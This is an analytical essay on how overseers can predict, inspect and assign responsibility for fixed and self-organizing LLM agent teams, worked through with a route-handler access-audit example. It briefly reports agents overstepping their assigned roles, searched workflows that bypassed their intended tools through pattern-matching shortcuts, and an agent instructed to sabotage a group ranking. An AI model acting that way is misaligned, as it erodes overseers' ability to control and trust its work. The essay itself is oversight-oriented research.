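# Predicting, Inspecting and Assigning Responsibility for Self-Organizing and Fixed-Structure AI Agent Teams

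## Fixed and self-organizing agent teams, and what an overseer has to do

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An agent is a large language model that works toward a goal in repeated steps, usually with tools such as search, files or a command line. For example, it might run a search, read the results and choose its next step. Researchers use the word "agent" loosely. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) noted in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* that the field had no agreed definition. Some "agents" in research designs are a single model call with its own instructions.

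Developers build teams of agents when a single agent handles a task badly. According to *WeaveMX* (Lukasiewycz, 2026), the usual reasons are that one model starts to drop instructions and skip sections over a long task, and that it tends to miss errors when it checks its own work. In one example, a model asked to explain rockets to a four-year-old wrote that a rocket flies "all the way to the stars", and a separate fact-checking agent caught the error.

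An agent's role is its job in the team, which its instructions and tools normally set. A team's communication structure is the pattern of who passes work or messages to whom. A design is a description of the team that a computer can run, whether a script, a graph or a set of instructions, and a run is one execution of the team on one task. For a pipeline in which a planner, a retriever, an executor and a verifier work in turn, *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the pipeline's definition, the part of it that a given question passes through, and the trace of searches, retries and verdicts. Overseers need this distinction because they can read the definition in advance, but only the trace shows what the agents did.

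In a fixed-structure team, people set the roles and communication structure before any task arrives. In a self-organizing team, either a single designer model or the member models themselves choose the roles, connections or code for the task.

### Who chooses the team, and when

In the oldest arrangement, people choose everything in advance. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) writes the working procedure of a small software company into the instructions of five agents. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. An architect turns that document into a list of files and interfaces, a project manager splits the list into tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a quality engineer writes the tests. They post their documents to a shared pool, and each agent starts work only when all the documents it depends on are there.

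Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, built a chain of design, coding and testing. Two agents work on each subtask, one giving instructions and the other responding, until they agree. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists ChatDev's seven roles, from chief executive officer to tester. An agent may change roles between phases, but the phase determines its new role, and people designed the phases. Both systems are old for this field, but they remain the clearest examples of teams in which people planned every handover.

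A search program can also design agent systems before the real tasks arrive. Hu, Lu and Clune had a model, which they call a meta agent, write new systems as program code. The search starts with an archive of known designs. Each round, the meta agent describes a new idea, implements it and reviews it twice for novelty. The search program then scores the result on sample problems and adds it to the archive. On a set of visual puzzles, the search ran for 25 rounds. Its best design sent draft answers through an elaborate feedback stage, which the meta agent had assembled from ideas that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12.

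*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar search and illustrates the steps with school mathematics problems. Round 1 was a blank template with a single call to a model. Rounds 2 and 3 each added one ready-made building block, and rounds 8 and 10 reworded instructions. Some changes failed. In round 5, the program added a reviewer that altered answers without any further reasoning, and accuracy fell. The search kept the best design it had found. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) also used AFlow. Its search of up to 20 rounds cost about 44 US dollars and produced one Python script.

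Searched designs are neither clearly fixed nor clearly self-organizing. A model chose them, but it did so in advance and for a whole class of tasks, and *DyFlow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that they do not change once the search has built them. An overseer can therefore read a searched design as a finished script before anyone uses it, much as they would read a human plan. But no person can explain why each step is there, and the only recorded reason may be that the score went up.

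Other systems write a new design for every task. *FlowBank* (2026) cites MAS-GPT, a model trained to produce an entire multi-agent system from a single query. Anthropic offers a commercial version in Claude Code, where the model writes a script that starts and coordinates many agents. DyFlow's designer model plans one stage at a time, reading a summary of each stage's results before planning the next, so the full design exists only once the task is over.

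Finally, agents can choose their own roles. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested a protocol in which agents act in a fixed order. Each agent reads the finished work of those before it, then either picks a role and contributes or stays out. In one test, 16 agents gave themselves 115 different roles across ten tasks, of a kind that includes planning a company's move to a new security system. Across the wider experiment, eight agents produced 5,006 distinct role names. That count probably overstates the variety of the work, since two names for the same job count twice, but nobody could have listed the roles beforehand. A human still set the order in which the agents acted, so even this team was only partly self-organizing.

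*FlowMAS* (2026) instead classifies systems by technique, with a separate category for pruning methods, which start with a full network of agents and switch some off for each run. For an overseer, pruning is the mildest form of self-organization because every agent that could appear is already in the network. The overseer therefore knows the largest possible team, though not the actual one.

### The three jobs of an overseer

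An overseer is the person or body that must anticipate, inspect and answer for what a team does. Anticipating means working out before a run which agents will exist, what they will be able to access and what could go wrong. Inspecting means reading the design and checking the work as it passes from one agent to another. When something has gone wrong, the overseer must trace the fault to a step or a design choice and decide which person or organization answers for it. A fixed plan helps with all three tasks, but with some more than others.

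A fixed structure most clearly helps an overseer predict what a team will do. The overseer of a MetaGPT team knows there will be five agents, only some of them can run code, and tests come after coding. Lukasiewycz describes what happens without declared stages: repeated runs drift into different folder layouts, skip intermediate results or bypass verification steps. His evidence is thin, since he is arguing for his own tool and offers case studies rather than counts of how often such drift occurs. The mechanism is still plausible, because an agent that improvises its list of steps can leave one out, and nobody will notice the omission without a list to compare against.

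However, knowing a team's structure is not enough to predict how it will fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, ranging from unclear roles to missing checks on the output. Practitioners still cannot tell from this catalogue and their own team's specification which of the 14 to expect.

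A fixed plan can also be wrong in the same way every time. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) used MetaGPT as a baseline and found that files accumulated where the architect's early design had put them, not where the task expected them. Each agent worked from the previous agent's document, and none looked at the shared task environment. When such an error repeats, an overseer can at least learn to look for it.

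A fixed team is easier to inspect because its plan exists early and doesn't change. Yue and colleagues count this among the main attractions of fixed templates, because people can examine, restrict and test them before deployment, and what they find remains valid for the next task. A fixed chain also has known points during the run where it can be stopped. Qian and colleagues claim this for ChatDev, where a person can look at the solution to each subtask and spot a problem before the next phase builds on it.

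Self-organizing teams can still be inspected. Hu and colleagues argue that designs in program code are often readable, which makes them easier to debug, and this also applies to code that a model has just written. But inspection takes more work, because someone has to read a new design for each task, often with little time before it runs. Where the members choose their own roles, there may be no complete design to read.

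A fixed plan makes responsibility easier to assign because each step has a named agent and the plan has an author. Hong and colleagues borrowed the idea from human organizations, whose standard procedures set out what each member is responsible for. If the tests are missing, the fault lies first with the quality engineer's step, or with whoever wrote the plan if no step called for tests. Lukasiewycz adds that finance, healthcare and legal publishing require separation of duties and clear audit trails, and an organization can show both more easily when it declared the duties in advance. An agent's title, such as reviewer, narrows the search for a cause, but a person or organization still has to answer for the step because the agent cannot.

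### What a fixed plan leaves open

All of this concerns structure. What the agents write and do is not set in advance, so a fixed team can give different results on the same task.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's behaviour as a probability distribution over its next actions, given everything it has observed and done. The same instructions and history can therefore lead a language-model agent to take different actions. In a team, these differences spread because one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's history. If the architect divides the program into four files in one run and six in another, the engineer has different work to do in each.

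Yue and colleagues separate the choice of a structure from what happens when that structure runs. In terms of probabilities, with the sum taken over every structure the team might have:

P(run | task) = Σ P(structure | task) × P(run | structure, task)

In a fixed team P(structure | task) equals 1 for a single structure and 0 for all others. P(run | structure, task) stays spread over many possible runs. A self-organizing team has both kinds of spread at once. (A fixed plan may contain branches, such as "if the search fails, try once more". People wrote those in advance, so they belong to the structure, although which branch a run will take is again uncertain.)

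Developers of automatic design expect this uncertainty. Hu and colleagues scored each design five times on their puzzles to even out the models' randomness, and Zhang and colleagues ran each candidate five times and recorded both the average and the spread. Both groups kept the design the same across repetitions.

Agents given roles in written instructions do not always keep to them. Qian and colleagues found that agents that simply exchange replies may swap roles, repeat instructions back to each other or send empty answers, and they added instructions to curb this. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, measured how often ChatDev's agents still strayed. An agent overstepped its role at least once in ten turns in 46.4% of 500 test cases with Qwen2.5-7B and in 43.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, mostly while the "chief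 executive" and the "chief product officer" were settling the requirements.

The exact rates deserve little weight. Another way of counting badly formatted decisions raises the Qwen figure to 67.0%, and on a different set of software tasks the rates were 81.3% and 62.3%. Both models are also small and far behind those available in late 2026. The effect of retraining matters more. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the models behind the two agents but left ChatDev's plan unchanged, overstepping on the original 500 cases fell to 8.4% with Qwen and 0.2% with Llama, so the same plan can produce high or low rates depending on how the models are trained.

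Zhou and colleagues call role limits "soft" when they exist only in an agent's instructions. An agent can disregard an instruction, but it cannot use a tool that the surrounding program does not offer it. When an overseer reads in a plan that the reviewer "does not edit code", they need to find out whether the reviewer is only instructed not to edit or has no tool for editing.

### The example: 40 route handlers

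To compare the two kinds of team, suppose that a company wants a team of agents to find missing access checks in a web service. The service has 40 route handlers, each in its own file. A route handler is the code that answers requests at one of the service's addresses, for example by returning a customer's invoices or deleting an account. It should first check that whoever sent the request is allowed to see those invoices or delete that account. Without this access check, the handler serves anyone who finds the address.

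The fixed team has five agents. A planner assigns 20 of the 40 handlers to each of two checkers. The checkers read the code and note whether and where each handler has the access check. Both send their findings to a reviewer, which compares them with the code, and a reporter writes up the result for the company's engineers. People chose the four roles, the number of agents in each and the connections between them before this task came up, so a service with 400 handlers would get the same five agents.

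In the self-organizing case, the company gives the task to a model, and the model writes a script. The script lists the files that contain route handlers, then starts one checker for each file, with instructions the model wrote for this task. Each checker reads only its own file. The number of checkers is not written into the script but depends on the length of the list, so there are 40 if the list is complete.

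## Deciding which parts of the team a model may design

In the self-organizing version of the route-handler team, the model decides how many checkers to start, what to tell them and whether anyone reviews their findings. An overseer can grant these freedoms separately, for example by letting the model set the number of checkers but requiring a reviewer, or by letting it write the instructions but not choose the tools. Each decision left to the model is one the overseer can't know before the run, so leaving it to the model should make the work better or cheaper. Whether it does depends heavily on the task and the model, and the best-known result in favour of giving models this freedom mostly compares something else.

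### From an approved list to free code

A designer model has the least freedom when it can only pick the roles a task needs from an approved list, which people have written and tested beforehand. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that works this way for single steps. Developers declare each step's name, inputs, outputs and purpose, and a search program picks how to carry it out from a set of options, such as ordinary code, one model call or an agent with tools.

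An overseer can list every team that such a model could choose. Four approved roles and at most five agents allow 125 combinations, if the roles determine how the agents are connected. But approving each role does not make every combination safe. For example, an agent that reads customer records and an agent that posts to a public website may each be harmless alone but unsafe in the same team.

With a template, people fix the connections between agents and leave gaps for the model to fill. A template for the route-handler task might have one checker per file, one reviewer per checker and one reporter, with the checkers' instructions left blank. The overseer knows which agents report to which, what tools each agent has and, given the number of files, how many agents will run, but not what the checkers' instructions will be. The model might tell the checkers to look for a login but not to check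 whether the logged-in customer owns the invoice, and the result would still fit the template.

The model can also design the team's structure, but in a notation that limits the possible designs. *MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) uses a finite state machine, which is a list of situations, called states, with rules for moving between them. A designer model reads a description of a type of task, such as software development, and first writes the agents, each with a name, instructions and tools. It then writes the states, each with an agent that acts, an instruction for that agent, a list of agents that receive the result, and conditions for moving on. Finally, a model compares the states in pairs and merges those whose agents have similar roles.

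Before the run, the overseer can read the complete list of agents, tools and states and set a maximum number of moves. The overseer cannot know in advance which path the team will take through the states, because the conditions for each move are written in ordinary language and a model judges whether each output meets them. If a tester finds a missing function, the model may send the work back to the programmer or wrongly let it through.

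*MermaidFlow* (2025) uses a graph notation that a program can check before any agent starts. Each agent in the graph has a declared type of input and output. The search may insert a new agent v between agents a and b only if

output type of a = input type of v, and output type of v = input type of b.

The program also rejects graphs with disconnected agents. In a design written as ordinary Python, mistakes like these may appear only during the run. But the check covers only form, so it would reject a reviewer that receives the wrong type of input but accept one with useless instructions.

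A model has the most freedom when it may design the team by writing free code. It can write loops and conditions, and can start new agents depending on what earlier ones found. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the manual for this feature of Claude Code, describes such scripts. Before the model writes the script, an overseer knows only the limits of the program that will run it. Claude Code allows at most 1,000 agents per run and, by default, 16 at a time. The script itself cannot open files or run commands, although its agents can. Users can also set a size guideline, normally fewer than 10 agents, but it is only advice to the model, and a request that calls for more agents overrides it. Once the script exists, people can read it, though they may not fully understand it and it may not state the number of agents.

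### Search first, review, then freeze

An overseer can also let a model design the team freely before deployment but not change the design afterwards. A model or search program proposes designs, people test them on sample tasks, someone reads the best one, and the organization runs it unchanged until it approves another. Claude Code supports a simple version of this. A user can save the script from a successful run as a command, then rerun it with new input, such as a different list of files.

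The overseer then has test scores as well as a finished script to read. Besides the script, the frozen version needs to name the models, tools and instructions. In Claude Code, for example, an agent runs on the session's current model unless something assigns it another, so the same saved script may start different models in March and in June.

The review matters because a search can find designs that nobody intended. Kumar and colleagues had programs write workflows, or fixed sequences of steps, for eight tasks. For three of the tasks, the programs wrote workflows that used no language model. These workflows were Python code, sometimes hundreds of steps long, that extracted facts from the question by pattern matching and then searched for the answer. Most of these shortcuts also worked on new questions, but they bypassed the tools that the designers meant the workflow to use. If an overseer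 had approved such a workflow as "a team with a reviewer" because it scored well, it would have contained neither a team nor a reviewer.

Searched workflows can still beat human-designed ones. With the same human-made tools, one of the search methods raised the average score on the eight tasks from 0.55 to 0.69 and cut the average cost from $0.49 to $0.37 per 100 questions. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Kumar and colleagues chose each workflow's best round using the same questions on which they report its score. The average also rose from 0.62 to 0.73 on the three reasoning tasks where no shortcuts appeared, so shortcuts don't explain all of the improvement.

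Searching costs money before the first real task. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, asked how many questions a design must answer before the search has paid for itself. They compared the designs that a meta agent found with a library of seven hand-made ones. If the search costs C₀, and the new design costs c per question and answers a share p correctly, then n questions cost C₀ + n × c in total. Write c′ and p′ for the hand-made design. The cost per correct answer is then the same for both when

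n = C₀ / (c′ × p / p′ − c).

If the bracketed term is zero or negative, the search never recovers its cost. In practice the new designs cost more per question, so the search could recover its cost only if accuracy rose by a larger proportion than cost per question. El and colleagues found a break-even point of about 15,000 questions for both reading comprehension and general knowledge, but none for mathematics or graduate-level science.

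They also found a flaw in the search method of Hu and colleagues, which shows the meta agent every earlier design. Its designs averaged 52.2% on test questions, compared with 55.9% when the meta agent ignored its own earlier attempts and 49.0% for the best hand-made designs. A better search might therefore recover its cost sooner. The calculation also leaves out the time people spent on the hand-made library. Other methods use far fewer tokens (the word fragments in which providers count text). Zhang, Liu and Xiao used 5,378 tokens to design a software team and 42,374 to run it on six tasks.

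### What Dochkina's experiment compared

The largest experiment supporting more freedom for agents is Dochkina's, which used eight models, teams of 4 to 256 agents and more than 25,000 task runs. It covered eight protocols (rules for how agents coordinate), and she reports four of them in detail.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Pilot score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, then the others work at the same time | 0.640 | 0.767 |
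| Sequential | Each agent chooses after reading the finished work of those before it | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce an intended role, then make a final choice | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | All agents choose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

The pilot used eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini, and the later test used 16 running Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Dochkina divided the sum by 16, so scores run from 0.25 to 1. Sequential beat Shared by 44% in the pilot and Coordinator by 14% in the later test. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, it beat Coordinator by about 12%.

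The result behind her title, that self-organizing agents "outperform designed structures", compares two ways of letting models design a team, rather than a model's design with a human's. The Coordinator is itself a model that assigns new roles for each task, so its team is also self-organizing, with one designer model instead of many. The protocols also differ in what agents can see. Sequential agents read finished work, while agents under a Coordinator work at the same time and cannot. The gain may come from that difference rather than from the free choice of roles, and people can also write a fixed plan in which each agent reads the earlier work.

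Dochkina tested free roles directly against fixed ones, with eight agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed, a gain of 3.5%. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a loss of 9.6%. On the judge's 16-point scale, Claude gained about a third of a point and GLM-5 lost nearly a whole one. She gives no significance test for either difference. GLM-5 had, however, done better under Sequential than under Coordinator. Both results would be expected if reading earlier work helped GLM-5 and choosing its own role did not, though the tests also differed in team size.

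Her explanation is that self-organization needs a capable model, and that weaker models do better with a fixed structure. Two models are weak evidence for such a threshold. She also points out that Claude scored 0.689 in larger teams with fixed roles, well below its 0.875 under Sequential. But DeepSeek scored higher in the fixed-role teams (0.978) than under Sequential (0.829). The two experiments had different team sizes and set-ups, so neither comparison is much evidence about the effect of freedom.

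The 256-agent result comes from teams running GPT-4.1-mini on the simplest class of task. Quality did not differ significantly between 64 and 256 agents, and about 45% of the agents in the largest teams were idle.

The role counts are the hardest result to reconcile with an approved list of roles. Agents produced 5,006 different role names in teams of eight and 5,010 in teams of 64, so the number hardly depended on team size. A short list would have excluded nearly all of these names, though perhaps little of the work agents did under them. None of the four main protocols makes agents choose from such a list, so the experiment cannot show how much of Sequential's advantage would remain if they had to.

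All the tasks were synthetic, and all the judges were models, which may favour longer answers. Dochkina acknowledges both limits and plans a check with human graders. Sequential is also slow, because the sixteenth agent has to wait for the fifteen before it.

*OOPMAS* (2026) also supports the idea that the designer model's strength matters. It describes a system that designs a new team for every question. The system's accuracy on a mixed set of tasks rose from 51.0% with the small model GPT-5-nano to 92.4% with GPT-5.2. With GPT-5-nano, a fixed design from the AFlow search was more reliable, because GPT-5-nano often could not write working agents. Designing a team for each question also cost considerably more, especially when a hard question needed several rounds of repair.

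Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2026), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, report a seemingly opposite result, with significant gains for weak models where earlier methods collapse. Their agents first answer a question independently, then rate one another's answers using an approximation of the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit among group members. Agents with high ratings then send messages to the others. Only the connections vary, and a set procedure determines them, so no model has to be good at designing teams. An overseer with a weak model might therefore let the connections vary while keeping the roles fixed.

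### What fixing the structure gains or costs

Kumar and colleagues compared fixed and dynamic workflows on 19 tasks, including medical calculations, tax rules and meeting schedules. The dynamic version was an agent that had the same tools as the fixed workflow but chose each step after seeing the previous result. Fixed workflows scored 0.64 on average and cost $0.70 per 100 examples, while dynamic ones scored 0.56 and cost $1.66. The fixed version was cheaper on all 19 tasks but more accurate on only 12. Its accuracy advantage was largest on tasks with set procedures, such as tax rules, where it scored 0.50 and the dynamic version scored 0.15.

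The fixed workflows had one advantage in the comparison, because people had tuned them on sample tasks while the dynamic agent ran on a default instruction. The experiment also used DeepSeek-V3.1, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. The dynamic agent planned step by step, so the result may not apply to a model that writes a whole team script before starting. The difference in cost is easier to trust, since an agent that decides every step has to reread its growing history each time.

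In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) went further and removed roles altogether. Four different models discussed each question for four rounds, then chose an answer by majority vote. On five sets of test questions, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% lower than they would have by always following the member who had the right answer. The gap was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the teams scored 28.0% instead of 47.5%.

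That standard is hard to meet because it requires identifying which member to trust on every question. The teams did only slightly worse than their best single member on four of the five sets, for example 28.0% against 29.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. The gap was larger in mathematics, at 63.0% against 73.5%. A company that paid for four models and a discussion would therefore have done no better than with the best model alone.

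A second group of tests suggests why. In one, agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent had the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. The team's error was 78.7% larger than the expert's. When Pappu and colleagues told the team who the expert was, the gap did not shrink. The other agents kept proposing compromises between the expert's ranking and their own, and the errors grew as teams went from two to four to eight agents. This habit of compromising also meant that an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage. These tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small and old models.

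Pappu and colleagues conclude that current teams will probably need explicit roles and workflows. Their results are consistent with that advice but don't test it, because they did not compare the discussions with a team whose roles people had assigned. The results also contradict Dochkina less directly than they seem to. Agents under Sequential add work in turn and may stay out, so they never have to settle on an average. The harm may come from open discussion rather than from letting agents choose their roles. For the route handlers, this is a reason not to let checkers vote on a finding, because three careless checkers could outvote the one who had traced the code.

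Some comparisons favour generated teams. In *HierFlow* (2026), generated workflows beat human-designed ones on all five benchmarks (sets of test tasks with known answers), which cover questions about documents, mathematics and short programs. These tasks involve little of the long work with files and tools that companies use agents for.

Zhang, Liu and Xiao's designer produced a team that passed 85% of the checks on five software tasks, compared with 35% for the human-made MetaGPT. When they removed the team's ability to return to an earlier state, its score also fell to 35%. The advantage seems to come from sending faulty work back to the programmer, which a person can write into a fixed plan. On machine-learning tasks, a human-designed system built for such tasks scored slightly higher than the team, at 0.86 against 0.83.

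### Predicting which structure suits a task

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such case-by-case comparisons with a rule. They compared a single agent with four human-designed team structures. In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their results. In a centralized team, one agent divides the work and checks the results, while in a decentralized team all the agents debate. A hybrid team has a central agent but also allows some direct exchange between agents. They tested 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks, giving every structure the same computing budget.

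Adding agents greatly improved performance on some tasks and greatly reduced it on others. In financial analysis, where separate agents can study company filings, news and operations, a centralized team raised the success rate from 0.349 to 0.631, an 80.8% increase. In a Minecraft crafting task, where each step depends on the one before, an independent team lowered the success rate from 0.568 to 0.170, a 70% decrease. Overall, adding agents changed performance by an average of −0.3%.

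Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to properties such as the number of tools, the language model's ability and a single agent's success rate. It picked the best structure for 87% of the held-back configurations, where random guessing would be right for 20%. It was much worse at predicting the actual scores, explaining about 37% of their variation, and it did poorly on types of task missing from its data. An overseer can use it to choose between structures for a familiar kind of task, but not to forecast how well the team will do.

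Their best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It comes from two terms in the fitted equation, which make the benefit of more agents proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate on a standardized scale. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. The rule has exceptions in their own data. On office tasks, a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time and a decentralized team still did 5.6% better. On command-line tasks, a single agent managed only 34.4% and a centralized team did 19.2% worse. The term that multiplies P also lost its statistical significance when the authors allowed for results from the same benchmark being related. The 45% figure is a good reason to test a single agent first, but a poor reason to reject a team without testing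 it.

### Choosing for the 40 route handlers

The overseer can begin with that test. Engineers could copy ten handlers they have already checked by hand, delete the access check from some of the copies, and give the set to one agent. If the agent finds nearly every missing check, adding more agents is unlikely to improve accuracy, although the company may still want them for speed or because one agent loses track over 40 files.

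The task divides well because people can mostly judge each handler separately. But many web services keep the access check in shared code that runs before any handler. Checkers that each read only one handler's file would then report a missing check in all 40 handlers, and every report would be false. Someone has to read the shared code first and tell the checkers what it does. The team needs this step on every run, so people should specify it in advance rather than leave it to the model.

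The number of files changes between runs, but the roles do not, so letting a model invent roles has little benefit here. Listing the files does not need a model's judgment either, because an ordinary program can make the list and pass it to the script. In the sample script that Anthropic publishes for this task, an agent makes the list, and if it misses a file, no checker will see that file's handler.

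The sample script also has no reviewer. It starts one checker per file and returns their findings, which is the structure Kim and colleagues call independent. That structure had the lowest average success rate of the five, at 0.370, compared with 0.463 for centralized teams and 0.466 for a single agent. The script also drops the results of checkers that failed, so a handler whose check didn't finish is missing from the output. Anthropic suggests asking for a second agent to challenge each finding, which catches false alarms but not handlers that a checker wrongly cleared.

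The overseer should therefore require a reviewer for every handler and a final count of the results against the list of files. Dochkina proposes instead that people set the mission and approve the standards while the system controls its own coordination, but she has not tried this in practice. In this case, the model could then leave out the reviewer unless a standard required one.

The remaining design is a template. One agent reads the shared code, each of the 40 handlers gets one checker and one reviewer, and a reporter writes up the result, for a total of 82 agents. A service with 400 handlers would need 802, which is still under Claude Code's limit of 1,000. People choose the tools, and they allow checkers and reviewers only to read files. The model writes the checkers' instructions to suit the programming language and how this service handles logins.

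If the company repeats the audit every month, it should freeze those instructions too, once they have passed the ten-handler test and an engineer has read them. A long automated search for better instructions would make little sense, because at 40 handlers a month the company would need more than 31 years to reach the 15,000 examples at which El and colleagues' searches broke even. That figure comes from other kinds of task, but it would have to be far too high to change the decision.

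Free code suits a service whose layout nobody has seen, because nobody can write a template for it in advance. Suppose the company buys a competitor whose service mixes three programming languages and keeps its handlers in no standard place. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* argues for scripts written to order because a fixed workflow has to cope with every edge case and so tends to be generic. The argument is a good one here, even though it comes from the seller. The overseer could let the model write the script, then have someone read it and try it on one directory before running it on the rest. If the company expects to audit that service again, the script can also serve as a first draft of its template.

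Whatever the overseer lets the model design, they should repeat the ten-handler test when the model changes. Free roles helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly and hurt GLM-5, so the same decision may not suit a replacement model.

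## Measuring how far teams and results differ between runs

A team that passes the ten-handler test once may fail it the next time, even with the same model and instructions. An overseer can't rely on one good result without knowing how much results vary between runs. People also mean different things by "run it again", and the same team can look steady under one meaning and erratic under another.

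### Replays, re-runs and redesigns

A replay reproduces a past run from its stored results, without running the models again. If a checker wrongly cleared a handler in March, a replay in June will show the same mistake. The replay matches the original as long as the team record holds every result the run used. A replay helps an overseer find out what happened, but it is not evidence that the team would do the same thing in a new run.

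A re-run executes the same design with new answers from the models. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) describes two runs of one workflow with identical files, the same prompt and the same random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices). In the first run, the agent finished its task and won all six comparisons with a plain agent's work. In the second, it kept checking the same log until a loop detector stopped it, and it lost all six. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that saving the script and the seed doesn't guarantee the same result.

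In a redesign, the designer model writes a new team for the same task, and that team then runs. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) tested three coding systems, each of which wrote agents for ten workflows until it had ten working agents per workflow. This took 371 attempts in total, 71 of which failed. The failure rate was 46.4% for a weather workflow and zero for three simpler workflows. The working agents also differed in how precisely they used the specified tools. The coefficient of variation of their scores for tool use (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.63 for the most consistent system and 1.05 for the least consistent.

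Fixed teams and frozen designs need only replays and re-runs. If a model writes a new team for every task, the overseer also has to test redesigns, because re-running one design doesn't show how much the model's designs vary.

### Why runs differ

The best-known cause is sampling. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the program around it turns the scores into probabilities:

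pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature, and lowering it makes the highest-scoring token more likely. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an example with four possible tokens, which have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 45% at a temperature of 2, 64% at 1 and 87% at 0.5. The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities. In an agent, a few different tokens can change an action as well as the wording. For example, a support agent may look up an order in one run and pass the case to a person in another.

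Most commercial services don't return identical output at temperature zero, even though the program normally takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The remaining differences arise because computers round intermediate results, so the order of addition can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

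Horace He explained how this affects language models in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. A provider's server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the scores. Willison (2025) quotes Horace He's conclusion that the main cause of the nondeterminism is the changing load on the server, and that this happens on ordinary processors as well as graphics chips. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but customers don't control who else is using the service.

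Such small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied, because they can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities across several models and types of chip, and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A team of 82 agents makes far more of these close choices than a single model call does.

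He's group published replacement operations that give the same result whatever the batch, and used them to run the small model Qwen3-8B deterministically. An organization that hosts its own models can do the same, but a customer of a commercial service usually can't. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that automated tests and model judges often rely on temperature zero being repeatable. If a model judge grades the team, some of the measured variation may come from the judge.

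Providers also change the models and machines behind their services. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes. For *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat 18 published studies that used OpenAI models. Only five came with enough material to run, and none of them reproduced fully. Missing material was therefore a bigger obstacle than changing models, and an overseer can prevent this problem by saving the instructions, settings and test data.

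Tools and data can also change between runs, as when a database gains rows, a web page disappears or a search times out. Hydari and Iqbal argue that a repeated run is a different experiment unless the tester freezes or records these inputs. Limits in the surrounding program can also turn a small delay into a failure. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the screens in cars. The researchers ran six of its tests five times each, and three gave the same outcome every time. Most of the variation in the other three came from runs that used up their retries or steps before reaching a verdict. An overseer should count such runs separately from wrong answers, because a higher step limit may fix them.

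In self-organizing teams, all these causes also affect the design step, where one different choice can add or remove an agent. *RobustFlow* (2026) found that generated workflows can change structure when someone rewords the request. To measure variation between redesigns, an overseer should therefore keep the wording fixed and test different wordings separately.

### Measuring consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures of how consistently an agent behaves. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher means more consistent.

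Outcome consistency covers success and failure. If pₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t, and there are N tasks, then

outcome consistency = (1/N) × Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The score is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs that succeed. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The formula comes from dividing the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1.

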